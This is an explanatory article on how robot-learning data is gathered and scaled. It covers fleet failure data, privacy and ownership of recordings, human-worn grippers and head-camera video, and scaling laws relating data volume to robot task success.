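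The most informative events also become scarcer as the robots improve. The number of failures a fleet records each day is

failures per day = N × a × p

where N is the number of robots, a is the number of attempts each robot makes per day, and p is the chance that an attempt fails. If 100 robots each make 500 attempts a day and fail 2 percent of the time, they record 1,000 failures. Once the failure rate drops to 0.1 percent, they record only 50, probably with many different causes. The company would then need 2,000 robots to record as many failures as before. To keep up its supply of failures, a fleet has to grow as fast as its failure rate falls.

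Driving is an extreme example. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault. That is about 180 crashes in total, or one every 100,000 hours at 15 miles an hour. Near misses and remote interventions are more common and also informative, but most of the mileage is uneventful.

Routine successes still have some value. Amin and colleagues made their robots faster at folding T-shirts when few failures were left to remove, and the 96-robot method needs a large stock of successes to search for good examples. So learning shouldn't stop when failures become rare, but each additional hour will probably improve the policy less.

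A robot must also be useful before anyone will pay for it, which makes it hard to get started. Google's fleet needed far more practice in classrooms than it got in offices. Goldberg suggests that conventional engineering can help, and remote staff can also take over when a robot gets stuck. If a robot works alone 70 percent of the time, one person can cover at most three robots. At 96.4 percent, the limit is about 27, or fewer in practice because some robots will need help at the same time. A company could deploy a robot early, accept high labour costs at first, and use the staff's corrections to reduce those costs.

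This plan suits laundromats and warehouses, where the work is repetitive and most mistakes do little harm. It suits homes less well, because a household robot would face a wide range of tasks from the first day, with less work to record in each home and more breakable objects around it.

So far, the evidence covers only parts of the cycle. Weave and Ultra have shown that data from customers can improve a model, and Recap improved over two rounds of collection. Google ran its loop for two years but wasn't selling the service. None of these projects has published figures showing that better robots won more customers and that the added data then clearly improved the robots again.

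### Consent and ownership

An operator in a data factory knows about the recording and is paid for it. In a home, a robot's cameras may capture children, visitors, letters and medicines. The householder can agree to this, but a visitor may not know the robot is recording. When the robot gets stuck, a remote worker may also see the room live.

Weave says its robots fold clothes in homes as well as laundromats, and its recordings have gone into Physical Intelligence's pretraining data. A customer's data can therefore pass from the company that runs the robot to the one that builds the model. At a laundromat, some of the clothes may belong to people who have never dealt with either company. The published account of the partnership does not cover what customers agreed to or whether they can have recordings deleted.

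Businesses worry instead that video from a warehouse can reveal what it ships, how quickly and with what equipment, and that a competitor may later use a policy trained on the video. In Ambi Robotics' announcement of PRIME-1, Goldberg describes the training data as "proprietary warehouse data", although the recordings show parcels that Ambi's machines were sorting for other companies. The contract would normally determine who may use such recordings and for what. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Ambi now licenses its software for other makers' robots, which will also bring in more data for PRIME-1, so the same question will arise for those robots.

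Customers benefit in return, because their robots learn from mistakes that other robots made elsewhere. A company could also protect customers by uploading only failures and interventions, blurring faces, or training a separate policy for each customer. Separate policies protect customers best, but they give up the shared experience that makes fleet learning attractive.

Recordings are harder to remove after training, because the policy keeps what it learned from them. Recap starts each round of fine-tuning from the same pretrained model, so a developer could leave one customer's recordings out of the next round with little extra work. Weave's recordings, however, went into pretraining, so Physical Intelligence would have to repeat that much larger stage without them to remove their influence completely.

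## The case for recording people instead of robots

All the methods described so far need a robot on site, and robots are expensive, slow and few. Supporters of recording people argue that developers should instead collect data from people, who already handle objects all day in homes, shops and factories. A developer can pretrain a policy on recordings of people's hands, then adapt it with a little data from the robot that will do the work. NVIDIA (2026) built its GR00T N1.7 robot model on the premise that "human data is the most scalable source of robot intelligence".

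A recording of a person contains no robot commands, so developers have to derive them. They can give people a gripper like the robot's and track the gripper's path, or film bare hands and map the fingers to a robot's joints.

### From a handheld gripper to a robot's commands

The best-known handheld gripper is UMI, which Chi, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Universal Manipulation Interface*. It is made of plastic, weighs 780 grams, and has a trigger, two soft fingers and a GoPro camera. A person does the task with it, and the developers later fit the same fingers and camera to a robot. The policy therefore gets almost the same camera images in training and in use.

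The GoPro camera is the only sensing device, so software has to recover the gripper's path from the video. The person first films the scene for about a minute, and the software builds a map from visible details. In later recordings, it compares each picture with the map to calculate where the camera was. The camera's motion sensors cover brief gaps when the picture blurs. Compared with a motion-capture system, the average error was 6.1 millimetres in position and 3.5 degrees in angle. Printed markers on the fingers show how wide the gripper is open.

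A path through somebody's kitchen is no use to a robot in a laboratory, so the team describes each movement relative to the gripper's current pose (its position and orientation). If T₀ is the pose now and Tₜ is the pose at a later time t, the action is

Aₜ = T₀⁻¹ × Tₜ

When the policy runs on a robot whose gripper has the pose R₀, the commanded pose is

target = R₀ × Aₜ

Suppose a person moves the gripper 10 centimetres forward and 2 down to reach a cup. A robot repeating this action would move its gripper the same way if the gripper points straight ahead, or 10 centimetres to the left and 2 down if it points left. The robot's controller works out the joint angles.

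Chi and colleagues tested this on a robot that had to set an espresso cup on a saucer with the handle to the left. The robot succeeded in all 20 attempts with relative movements. It succeeded in only 5 when positions were measured from its base, probably because the map and the robot's coordinates were slightly misaligned. It succeeded in 16 when each step was described relative to the previous one, since small errors add up.

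Timing also needs correcting, because a robot's camera, computer and motors all lag, while the handheld recordings have no delay. The team measured the robot's delays, discarded predicted movements whose time had already passed, and sent the rest early. With this correction, a robot tossing objects into bins got 87.5 percent of them in, compared with 57.5 percent without it.

The main benefit is that people can record almost anywhere. In 12 person-hours, three people recorded 1,400 cup demonstrations at 30 locations, including homes, restaurants and outdoor spots. A policy trained on these recordings succeeded in 43 of 60 attempts at two new places, a café table and a wet black fountain. A policy trained only on laboratory recordings failed all 20 attempts there and didn't move towards the cup. The laboratory set had only 305 demonstrations, so the variety of locations may not explain the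 whole difference.

UMI was more than three times as fast as teleoperation with a 3D mouse on the cup task, but only about half as fast as a bare hand. Chi and colleagues attribute the gap with the bare hand to UMI's weight and bulk, and to its moving in fewer ways than a hand. Several later designs are lighter. People wear YAM-UMI and TinyUMI on the hand, and *A Head Camera Is (Almost) All You Need* (2026) describes a glove with no electronics, used with one head-mounted camera that tracks the hand and films the scene.

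### From a filmed hand to a robot's joints

Egocentric video, filmed from a person's head, leaves the hands free, so it can record five-fingered movements that a two-fingered gripper cannot. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used 20,854 hours of such video to train policies for a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom (independent joint movements).

As the first section explained, software can trace a hand's path by combining estimates of the camera's movement and the hand's pose. The *EgoScale* team's software tracks 21 points on each hand and calculates the wrist's pose in every frame:

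wrist in room = camera in room × wrist relative to camera

If the wearer turns their head to the right, a resting hand slides left in the picture. The multiplication cancels the head movement, so the hand correctly appears still. The team then describes the wrist's movement relative to its starting pose, much as UMI does for the gripper.

The fingers need another step, called retargeting. A program searches for the 22 joint angles that best reproduce the person's hand pose within the robot hand's limits. The policy learns to predict these angles as its actions. The person has no robot joints to measure, so the model receives a placeholder in place of the robot's measured state.

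Zheng, Niu and colleagues tried two simpler versions. When they trained on wrist movement alone, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. When they trained on fingertip positions and then converted these to joint angles, small errors produced impossible hand poses, and the robot lost its grip on cards and bottles. Training directly on joint angles gave the most consistent results.

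The hand estimates from ordinary video are noisy, so the team added 829 hours from *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025), recorded with Apple's Vision Pro headset, which tracked hands and fingers during recording. *World In Your Hands* (2025) similarly uses a wearable kit that locates itself to within centimetres, and includes more than 1,000 hours recorded in places such as factories, supermarkets and hotels.

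NVIDIA's newer GR00T 2, announced in *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), also learns from video in another way. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (Yi, 2026) reports that the model predicts future images together with the robot's movements. Video of a person inserting a part can therefore teach it what happens to the part, even if the hand's exact motion is uncertain.

### What the recordings leave out

The most obvious thing lost by recording people instead of robots is information about force. UMI's soft fingers bend as they squeeze, so the gripper's width gives an indirect measure of grip force, but it doesn't show how hard the person pressed a sponge against a plate. Video of bare hands contains even less force information. O'Shei (2026) notes in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that such video lacks joint torques and tactile feedback.

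People also make movements that a robot can't. When Chi and colleagues ran their cup policy on a second type of arm, it failed twice in 20 attempts, both times because a joint reached its limit. They can filter out impossible demonstrations if they know the robot's shape and where it will stand, but this loses one of the advantages of recording before choosing a robot. Retargeting keeps the robot's fingers within their limits, but a person's shoulder, elbow and waist may still put the hand somewhere the robot's arm can't reach.

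The camera views can also differ. UMI mostly avoids this by using the same camera on the robot, but a camera so close to the object has a poor view of the rest of the scene. UMI therefore uses a very wide lens, with small mirrors at the sides to help the policy judge depth. Head-camera video shows more of the room, but it shows a human hand where the robot's camera will show a robot hand. The *EgoScale* robot also had a camera on each wrist, and the ordinary head-camera videos lacked those views.

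UMI's tracking sometimes fails completely in rooms with plain white walls, because the software has too little to match against its map. This makes some homes and offices harder to record in than others.

### How the largest collections were made

The robotics company Generalist has one of the largest collections. In November 2025, its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of data from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. By April 2026, when Generalist announced GEN-1, the total had passed 500,000 hours, consistent with that rate.

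The 270,000 hours of recordings came from people wearing low-cost devices while doing millions of different activities. Many reports call this robot data, but according to the GEN-1 announcement, the base models for both GEN-0 and GEN-1 were trained without any. The company added to the confusion in an earlier post, which referred to "robot data operations" and to collection by "devices and robots". It also compared its total with those of well-known robotics datasets. The recordings should be grouped with YUBI's recordings of people using grippers, not with the hours that operators spent driving AgiBot's robots.

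Generalist has published little about the devices. It says it shipped thousands of "robot hands" to new regions, which suggests that at least some people use a device shaped like a robot's gripper. If so, the recordings differ less from robot data than video of bare hands would.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes more than 100,000 hours of recordings that the Chinese company Xiaomi collected with UMI-style grippers and head cameras. According to the project's summary, they cover over 1,700 scenarios in homes, businesses, industrial sites and outdoor spaces. People could not realistically watch all of this and write instructions, so Xiaomi's software cut each recording into clips of equal length, and a vision-language model described how the grippers and objects changed in each one. Labelling the whole collection this way took about two weeks.

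These labels differ from normal instructions. A clip's label might describe the right gripper moving a cup from the table to the shelf, whereas a person would tell a robot to put the cup away. The policy first learned to produce the change that a label described. Xiaomi then trained it on ordinary instructions, using recordings that people had divided into steps.

NVIDIA's Human-1M is larger still. O'Shei reports that the company holds a million hours and released 100,000 of them in November 2026, with first-person video, head and hand tracking, and written descriptions. With the tracking included, other developers don't have to estimate hand movements from the video.

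Another large public collection comes from factories. Labellerr's *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026* (2026) says 14,228 production-line workers in Southeast Asia wore camera glasses to record more than 100,000 hours of video for the company Build AI. That is about seven hours each. Build AI's *Egocentric-100K* (2025) sorts the videos by factory and worker and includes the lens measurements that software needs to estimate positions. Labellerr adds that Build AI released a successor with roughly a million hours in April 2026. Much of this factory work is probably repetitive.

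### Recruitment, pay, privacy and quality

Collectors can recruit people to wear cameras while they do their usual jobs, as Build AI did, or pay people to wear them while performing chores for the recording. *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings* (Zhou, 2026) describes the industry in China as mobilising large populations for this work. Recruits don't need to know how to operate a robot, so the potential workforce is much larger than for teleoperation.

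The work can be dull and poorly paid. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites a Rest of World report about Gao Bo, who earned 20 yuan an hour recording household chores six hours a day, for a daily total of 120 yuan (about $17). Buyers may specify the lighting, background and movements. They may also demand exclusive rights, which stop the seller from offering the footage to anyone else. Both practices weaken the case for recording people, because tight specifications reduce the natural variety that made UMI's recordings useful, and exclusive rights lead different companies to pay for recordings of the same chores.

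Collectors also differ in how many people they record. Human Archive collects more than 2,000 hours a week and sells the full dataset. Its sample, *500hr-samples*, includes 5,562 people, so if it contains the 500 hours in its name, each person contributed about five minutes on average. For a policy that has to work in unfamiliar homes, five minutes from each of 5,000 people is probably more useful than a month from each of three people.

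Head cameras raise the same privacy problems as robots working in homes. For Humaid's *EgoViz 120* (2026), a 120-hour dataset, trained operators agreed to both the recording and its public release, and software blurred their faces and those of people in the background. But blurring faces doesn't hide a letter or the inside of a home. Consent is also harder to judge in a factory, where a worker may find it difficult to refuse an employer. Some of these workers are recording the jobs that buyers of the data want robots to learn. Build AI's licence lets anyone use its videos commercially, so a worker who later objects has little chance of getting every copy deleted.

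Quality checks vary widely. Humaid says a model generated its labels and nobody checked them, and that mopping floors takes up 47 percent of the hours. Generalist buys recordings from several partners and compares them by training a model on each batch. This tests quality more directly than inspecting footage, because a policy may learn very little from a tidy recording. The batches range from set tasks to people doing whatever they like. Across eight batches, the worst had a prediction error only about 5 percent higher than the best on dexterous tasks, but the company still concludes that quality and variety matter more than volume.

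### How much robot data is still needed

Critics object that a person's body differs too much from a robot's, so developers still need robot data. *EgoScale* is their best example. Zheng, Niu and colleagues pretrained the model on human video, then trained it on 344 tabletop tasks that both people and robots had performed in matching scenes. The people wore tracking gloves and cameras arranged like the robot's. This second stage used about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot data.

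The team then trained the robot to fold a shirt using a single robot demonstration and 100 matched human demonstrations of the same task. Models that skipped either the human pretraining or the matched stage failed. EconoTimes points out that the project's main results don't show what human video can achieve alone. It also quotes Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, who told Rest of World that using human video to prepare robots for any environment is "just very unproven".

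Human video did better in other *EgoScale* tests. When the researchers left out the matched stage and gave the robot up to 100 demonstrations per task, more human video still led to better performance. On most tasks, human video without the matched data also worked better than the matched data without human video. So the model learned something useful from the ordinary video, but needed robot data to use it.

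The shape of the hand may matter too. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) raises the question of how much of the gain depended on a robot hand so similar to a person's. Zheng, Niu and colleagues also saw large gains on a humanoid with three-fingered hands, but only after adding data from that robot. Nobody knows whether the method would work as well for a suction cup or another tool unlike a hand.

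Generalist replies that very little robot data is needed. It says GEN-1 reached 99 percent success on the tasks it demonstrated, including folding boxes and packing phones, with about an hour of robot data for each. The model had to learn both the task and the robot's body from that hour, since it had never trained on either. This is the best answer so far to the objection about bodies. However, Generalist chose which tasks to show, and it says that other tasks did not reach the same level. It also used reinforcement learning and human guidance after pretraining, so human recordings plus an hour of demonstrations may not be enough to reproduce the result.

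Other developers use much more robot data:

| Project | Human recordings | Robot data |
|---|---|---|
| GEN-1 | Over 500,000 hours | About 1 hour per task |
| *EgoScale* | 20,854 hours, plus about 50 matched | 4 hours matched, plus 20 to 100 demonstrations for most tasks |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | Over 100,000 hours | Over 7,200 hours of its own, plus public datasets |
| GR00T 2 | 413,000 hours | 23,500 hours |

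Xiaomi's own robots supplied 85 percent of the examples it sampled in post-training, so robot data had a large role even though the human collection was much bigger. But Xiaomi wanted a robot that could follow many different instructions in unfamiliar homes straight away, whereas Generalist adapted its model to one job at a time. At an hour of robot data per task, a factory with five tasks would need only five hours, but a household robot might need to learn a thousand tasks, which would take 1,000 hours.

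The amount would be much smaller if a robot had to learn its own body only once and could then learn new tasks from people. GR00T 2 offers some evidence for this. Yi reports that a robot learned from human demonstrations to line a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wet it, succeeding 65 percent of the time. Nobody had teleoperated a robot through the task, though the robot still needed general movement data from its own body. An arm whose only demonstrations of assembling a toy truck came from a handheld gripper succeeded 60 percent of the time. These rates are too low for most paid work, but they suggest that people can supply much of the task-specific data.

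Generalist's models are also relevant to Levine's claim that robot data has to come first, because Generalist trained them on human data and added robot data afterwards. Their results show that this order can work, but not whether it works better, since Generalist has not published a comparison with a model that started from a similar amount of robot data. AgiBot's 200,000 hours of teleoperation would be enough to test this by training one model first on those hours and another first on an equal number of human hours, then comparing them on the same robot and tasks.

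## How much data a capable robot needs

The best-known estimate comes from Goldberg's August 2025 editorial. He reckoned that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest reported robot dataset held about one year of recordings. If a general-purpose robot needs as much data as a chatbot, and collection continues at the same rate, gathering it will take about 100,000 years. Goldberg used the figure to show the size of the problem. He expects a shorter wait because he thinks robots in paid work can speed up collection.

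### From tokens to years

Goldberg credits the conversion to Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence and does not set out the arithmetic, but it is easy to reconstruct. A year of continuous reading is 8,760 hours, so 100,000 years is 876 million hours. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes that an adult reads 300 words a minute and that a word averages 1.3 tokens. That makes 23,400 tokens an hour:

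years = tokens / (23,400 × 8,760)

At this speed, 100,000 years is about 20 trillion tokens, a plausible training set for a large model in 2025. Images add little if measured by viewing time, since a billion images at five seconds each take only about 160 years.

The result depends heavily on which language model's amount of training data a robot has to match. The same formula converts GPT-3's 300 billion tokens to about 1,500 years. Sawtell-Rickson's own total is 100 million hours, about a ninth of Goldberg's.

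The amount of robot data has also grown. AgiBot's 200,000 hours of teleoperation amount to 23 years, which would cut the gap from 100,000 times to about 4,400. NVIDIA's million hours of data from people at work would cut it to about 900, if an hour of human data counts the same as an hour of robot data.

The robotics blog post *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* counts tokens instead of time. It sets a target of 2 trillion tokens, the amount used to train the language model Llama 2, and assumes that a robot produces 10 useful tokens a second. One robot running without a break would need about 6,300 years. The post raises this to 70,000 years because much of a robot's day yields nothing useful, then divides by 1,000 robots, by ten for simulation and by another ten for human video, which brings the estimate down to 0.7 years.

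The last two divisors are weakly supported. They are loosely based on the proportions in which researchers mixed data in particular experiments, which don't show how much robot data an hour of simulation or video can replace. The estimate also depends heavily on how tokens are counted. The blogger notes that a single image takes up hundreds of tokens but treats nearly all of them as redundant. Counting even 100 tokens per image would cut the 6,300 years to 63.

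### Whether reading time is the right measure

Reading time measures how fast a person gets through text, which has little to do with how much a model learns from it. An hour of reading covers 18,000 words, most of them in sentences new to the reader, while an hour of towel folding might contain 140 very similar folds. By this reasoning, robots would need more hours than Goldberg's figure suggests.

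People need far less experience. An 18-year-old has been awake for roughly 105,000 hours and can fold towels, cook a meal and learn to use a new tool in minutes. Goldberg's 876 million hours is more than 8,000 times as long. But people also learn to speak from far fewer words than a language model needs, so the comparison shows that some learner can manage with this little experience, and current robot models may need much more.

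Most robot models also build on internet images and text, so a robot doesn't have to learn again what a towel looks like. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a policy for pouring from a bottle scored 0.90 out of 1 when its vision component had already been trained on images and 0.03 when that component started from scratch.

Harder tasks, however, require more than pretraining on vision and language. Physical Intelligence fine-tuned its π0.6 model on a set of challenge tasks proposed by the roboticist Benjie Holson, using under nine hours of data for most of them. The robots succeeded in 52 percent of attempts and averaged 72 percent progress. The company also fine-tuned a vision-language model with no robot pretraining, which completed none of the tasks and averaged 9 percent progress.

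Researchers also disagree about whether physical skill takes more data to learn than language. *Robot butlers on the horizon?*, an article from the University of California research institute CITRIS, reports that researchers expect handling objects in three dimensions to take much more data than language did. But a household robot needs only a small part of a chatbot's range, since it doesn't have to discuss tax law or write in dozens of languages. Experiments that vary the amount of data can narrow down the answer, though converting tokens to years can't settle it.

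### Variety against volume

In one of the most careful of these experiments, Lin and colleagues tested whether a policy improves because it has more demonstrations or because the demonstrations cover more places and objects. They collected over 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on a real robot.

Most of the work used two tasks. In one, the robot picked up a bottle, tilted it over a mug and set it on a coaster. In the other, it placed a computer mouse on a mouse pad, facing forward. For the main comparison, the team recorded about 110 usable demonstrations of each task in each of 32 places, with a different set of objects in each place. They then trained policies on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 places, using from 1/32 of the demonstrations to all of them. They tested every policy in new places with new objects. Testers scored each step from 0 to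 3 without knowing which policy they were watching, and the team rescaled the totals to a range of 0 to 1.

The published scores include four policies per task that had about 450 demonstrations each, spread over different numbers of places:

| Places | Demonstrations in each | Pouring score | Mouse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | About 110 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | About 55 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 16 | About 28 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
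| 32 | About 14 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Spreading the same effort over 16 places instead of 4 nearly doubled the mouse score. Using 32 places raised the mouse score further but left the pouring score unchanged, perhaps because each place then had too few demonstrations. When the team used about 55 demonstrations in each of the 32 places, the scores rose to 0.92 and 0.93. With only 8 places, doubling the demonstrations from about 450 to 900 didn't help.

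Using more objects in each place helped only when there were few places. Going from one bottle and mug to four raised the pouring score from 0.14 to 0.36 with one place, but made no difference with 16. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend recording about 50 demonstrations with one object and then moving somewhere else.

In a test of this recipe on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, four people collected enough data for both in one afternoon. In eight unfamiliar places, the robot succeeded in 87.5 percent of towel trials and 90 percent of charger trials.

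The tasks were easy. The towel was already folded several times, and the robot only had to fold it once more. The bottles were capped, so no water came out.

The team also fitted a scaling law, a curve that predicts how error falls as the data grows. They measured the shortfall, meaning the distance from a perfect score, against the number of places:

pouring shortfall = 1.068 × places^−0.579

mouse shortfall = 1.263 × places^−0.683

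The exponents imply that halving the shortfall takes about 3.3 times as many places for pouring and 2.8 times for the mouse task. To score 0.99 on the mouse task, a policy would need data from 1,191 places. The same calculation gives about 3,200 for pouring. Both forecasts are far beyond the 32 places in the experiment, and each curve is fitted to six points. The curves also assume that the shortfall can fall to zero. If some errors remain no matter how much data the policy has, it may never reach 0.99.

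These results suggest a much lower estimate than Goldberg's. Suppose a household robot needs 1,000 skills as simple as these, and learning one doesn't help with another. At 1,600 demonstrations per skill and 25 seconds per demonstration, it would need about 11,000 hours of data, or a little over a year of continuous recording. If each skill had to be demonstrated in 1,191 places instead of 32, with the same number of demonstrations in each place, the total would be about 410,000 hours. That is less than Generalist already has and about 1/2,000 of Goldberg's 876 million hours.

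The calculation is optimistic about how difficult tasks are. Assembling a cardboard box or cooking a meal takes far more than two or three steps, and Lin and colleagues expect more delicate tasks to need more demonstrations per place. The calculation also covers only the listed skills, while a general-purpose robot would have to follow instructions that nobody had planned for. Its assumption that learning one skill doesn't help a robot learn another is probably too pessimistic, though, as the pretraining results below suggest.

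### Scaling laws for pretraining

Generalist studied many tasks at once. It pretrained copies of GEN-0 on different amounts of its recordings of people, trained each copy further on 16 sets of tasks, and measured how well the copies predicted the next action. For a given set of tasks, the error followed a power law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the prediction error on recordings held back from training. D is the amount of pretraining data, which Generalist counts in action trajectories. D_c is a constant the company fits to the results, and it equals the amount of data at which the formula would give an error of 1. The exponent α determines how quickly more data reduces the error.

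To halve the error, a developer has to multiply the data by some factor k such that k^−α = ½, which gives k = 2^(1/α). D_c cancels out, so only the exponent matters. The exponents in this table are illustrative:

| α | Data needed to halve the error | Starting from 500,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 2 million hours |
| 0.25 | 16 times as much | 8 million hours |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times as much | 512 million hours |

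A small change in the exponent therefore moves the data target from an amount a large company could collect to one close to Goldberg's figure. Generalist uses its curves to forecast how well a model would predict clothes-handling movements after pretraining on a billion trajectories. Such forecasts are reliable only if the exponent stays the same over the whole range.

How much a model gains from more data also depends on its size. GEN-0 models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. A developer who tested only a 1-billion-parameter model might wrongly conclude that more data would not help.

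Zheng, Niu and colleagues found a different curve in *EgoScale*. They pretrained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of human video and fitted this line to the errors:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

The fit has an R² of 0.9983, where 1 would mean that every point lies on the line. The paper defines D as hours, but the formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours, with the error falling from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000.

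Each doubling of the data reduces the error by the same amount, about 0.002. Zheng, Niu and colleagues describe this as showing no diminishing returns, which is true per doubling but not per hour. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 hours helps as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, although the second step takes ten times as much additional data. The team doesn't extrapolate beyond its data, and this trend can't continue forever because it would reach zero error at about 3 million hours.

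*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* used a similar amount of data. Xiaomi had more than 100,000 hours of recordings, but its computing budget limited the comparison to about 20,000. With an eighth or a quarter of those hours, the model began to overfit, improving on its training data while getting worse on new recordings. With half or all of the hours, its error on new recordings kept falling. Doubling or quadrupling the number of parameters made less difference than adding data, which suggests that data was the main constraint at this scale.

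### Prediction error and task success

All these curves show how closely a model's predicted movements match a person's. A lower prediction error doesn't guarantee that the robot will produce what customers want, such as a folded shirt.

Lin and colleagues found that lower prediction error does not always mean better performance on a real robot. They trained two pouring policies, one by adjusting the whole vision component and the other by adjusting only a small set of added parameters. The second policy had lower prediction error (0.0049 versus 0.0060) but also scored lower on the real robot (0.72 versus 0.90). In another experiment, the prediction error rose but the robot performed better when the team increased the number of training objects to 16.

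The mismatch arises partly because the error is an average over every moment of a recording, and most moments are easy. An error of a few millimetres hardly matters while the gripper crosses an empty table, but it can determine whether the gripper grasps the mouse. The test recordings also show only situations that a person got into, whereas a robot has to deal with the results of its own mistakes.

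Small improvements can also have a large effect on long tasks. If a task has ten steps and the robot completes each one 95 percent of the time, it finishes the whole task 60 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it finishes 90 percent of the time.

The better studies therefore test real robots as well. *EgoScale* used five tasks, including sorting cards and moving liquid with a syringe. Average task completion, which gives credit for partial success, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of pretraining data to 0.71 with 20,000. Completion rose as the prediction error fell, so the error was a good indicator of real-world performance when only the amount of data changed.

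Xiaomi tested its models in unfamiliar homes on four jobs, including packing a bag and tidying a sofa. Post-training had covered the jobs but not the homes or the particular objects. Without pretraining on the handheld recordings, the robots succeeded 26 percent of the time. Pretraining on about 2,500 hours of recordings raised this to 53 percent, and 20,000 hours raised it to 75 percent. The first 2,500 hours thus added more than the next 17,500, and the last doubling, from 10,000 to 20,000 hours, added 6 percentage points. Success was still rising at 20,000 hours, and Xiaomi says there is no sign of saturation, but these results don't show what the company gained from its other 80,000 hours.

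*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) trained models on five amounts of human video, from none to 7,831 hours. It kept the robot data, the number of training steps and the final demonstrations the same, so the models with less video saw it more often. Success rose with each increase in video across four tasks that required skilled hand movements. The exact size of each gain is uncertain because there were only 20 trials per task, but the direction agrees with the other two studies.

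### What pretraining buys

Pretraining doesn't have to teach a robot every task if it makes new tasks cheap to learn. Generalist's results are the most striking evidence of this. In April 2026, Generalist compared GEN-1 with GEN-0 and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2 percent | 50 percent | 99 percent |
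| Folding boxes | 13 percent | 81 percent | 99 percent |
| Packing phones | 42 percent | 62 percent | 99 percent |
| Average | 19 percent | 64 percent | 99 percent |

GEN-1 needed about one hour of robot data for each task. In some tests, it matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task data.

The rise from 19 to 64 percent is good evidence for pretraining, because both models have the same basic design. The rise from 64 to 99 percent is much weaker evidence that more data helps. Generalist nearly doubled its recordings between the two models, but it also changed the pretraining method, added reinforcement learning and human guidance, and altered how the model runs on the robot. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each change contributed. The averages cover only three tasks, all repetitive jobs at a fixed station, and Generalist describes the tasks it has mastered as simple.

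In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reduced the task data much further. The model's memory holds the last 30 seconds of video and movements. Researchers put a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds into that memory, and the robot then tried the task without further training. It succeeded 59 percent of the time on average across ten tasks. When the researchers instead trained the model with ten small updates on five minutes of data, about 50 demonstrations per task, it succeeded 83 percent of the time.

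Those ten updates changed the model's parameters by less than 0.15 percent. Generalist takes this as a sign that the model mostly rearranged what it had already learned. This seems plausible. The tasks were short actions such as opening a zip, twisting the lid off a jar or taking money out of a wallet, and millions of recorded activities probably include many similar movements.

Other teams have found the same pattern with different data. In the test described earlier, the *EgoScale* robot scored 0.88 at folding a shirt after training on a single robot demonstration and matched human ones. In a similar test with one robot demonstration per bottle, it scored 0.55 at unscrewing caps. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* learned four new tasks, including refilling a printer, from an average of nine hours of data per task. It succeeded 75 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for π0.5. Xiaomi's project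 summary reports that four times as much task data raised the model's success rate to 85 percent, but this ten-point gain is uncertain because each task had ten trials.

These results change what the question is about. The total data a robot needs is

total = P + n × t

where P is the pretraining data, n is the number of tasks and t is the data for each one. With 500,000 hours of pretraining, 1,000 tasks at an hour each would add only 0.2 percent to the total. At five minutes each they would add 83 hours. Almost everything then depends on how large P has to be before t becomes small, and on whether it stays small for difficult tasks. Generalist says it can't yet see where the gains from more pretraining level off. But it also changed GEN-1.5's design during eight months of training, so its progress over that time doesn't give a clean curve for data alone.

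### New homes, objects and tasks

A robot that reaches a 99 percent success rate at one workstation may still fail in the next building. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) examined whether robots could apply what they had learned to new objects, places and tasks. They found that developers rarely demonstrate this ability, and called it the main bottleneck. Most demonstrations showed a robot fine-tuned for one task in one setting.

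They rated 11 jobs that involve handling objects:

| Rating in February 2026 | Jobs |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking varied items in warehouses |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting parcels, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Works in the laboratory with serious limits | Connecting cables in a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
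| Only fragments shown | Assembling furniture, cooking simple meals |

Unlike the other tasks, laundry folding and tidying transferred to new homes. Physical Intelligence's robots folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home and tidied bedrooms they had never seen. The tidying model was trained on data from about 104 homes and did nearly as well as one trained in the test homes. This fits what Lin and colleagues found about variety.

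But adapting to a new home may be easier for a robot than adapting to changes in the task. Rivière and Denain point out that nobody had tested whether a kitchen robot could handle dried food instead of fresh, or a dishwasher that was nearly full. In their cooking test, a robot that can already make one pasta dish must learn another from fewer than ten demonstrations, which no robot had attempted.

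The review came out before GEN-1, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* and GEN-1.5, which have weakened its conclusion somewhat. Xiaomi's robots worked in unfamiliar homes without extra training, and GEN-1.5 learned new actions from a few seconds of demonstration. Yet with 20,000 hours of pretraining, Xiaomi's robots succeeded 75 percent of the time on jobs that post-training had already covered, and GEN-1.5's tasks lasted only seconds. No robot has yet combined GEN-1's reliability with long, unfamiliar tasks in unfamiliar places.

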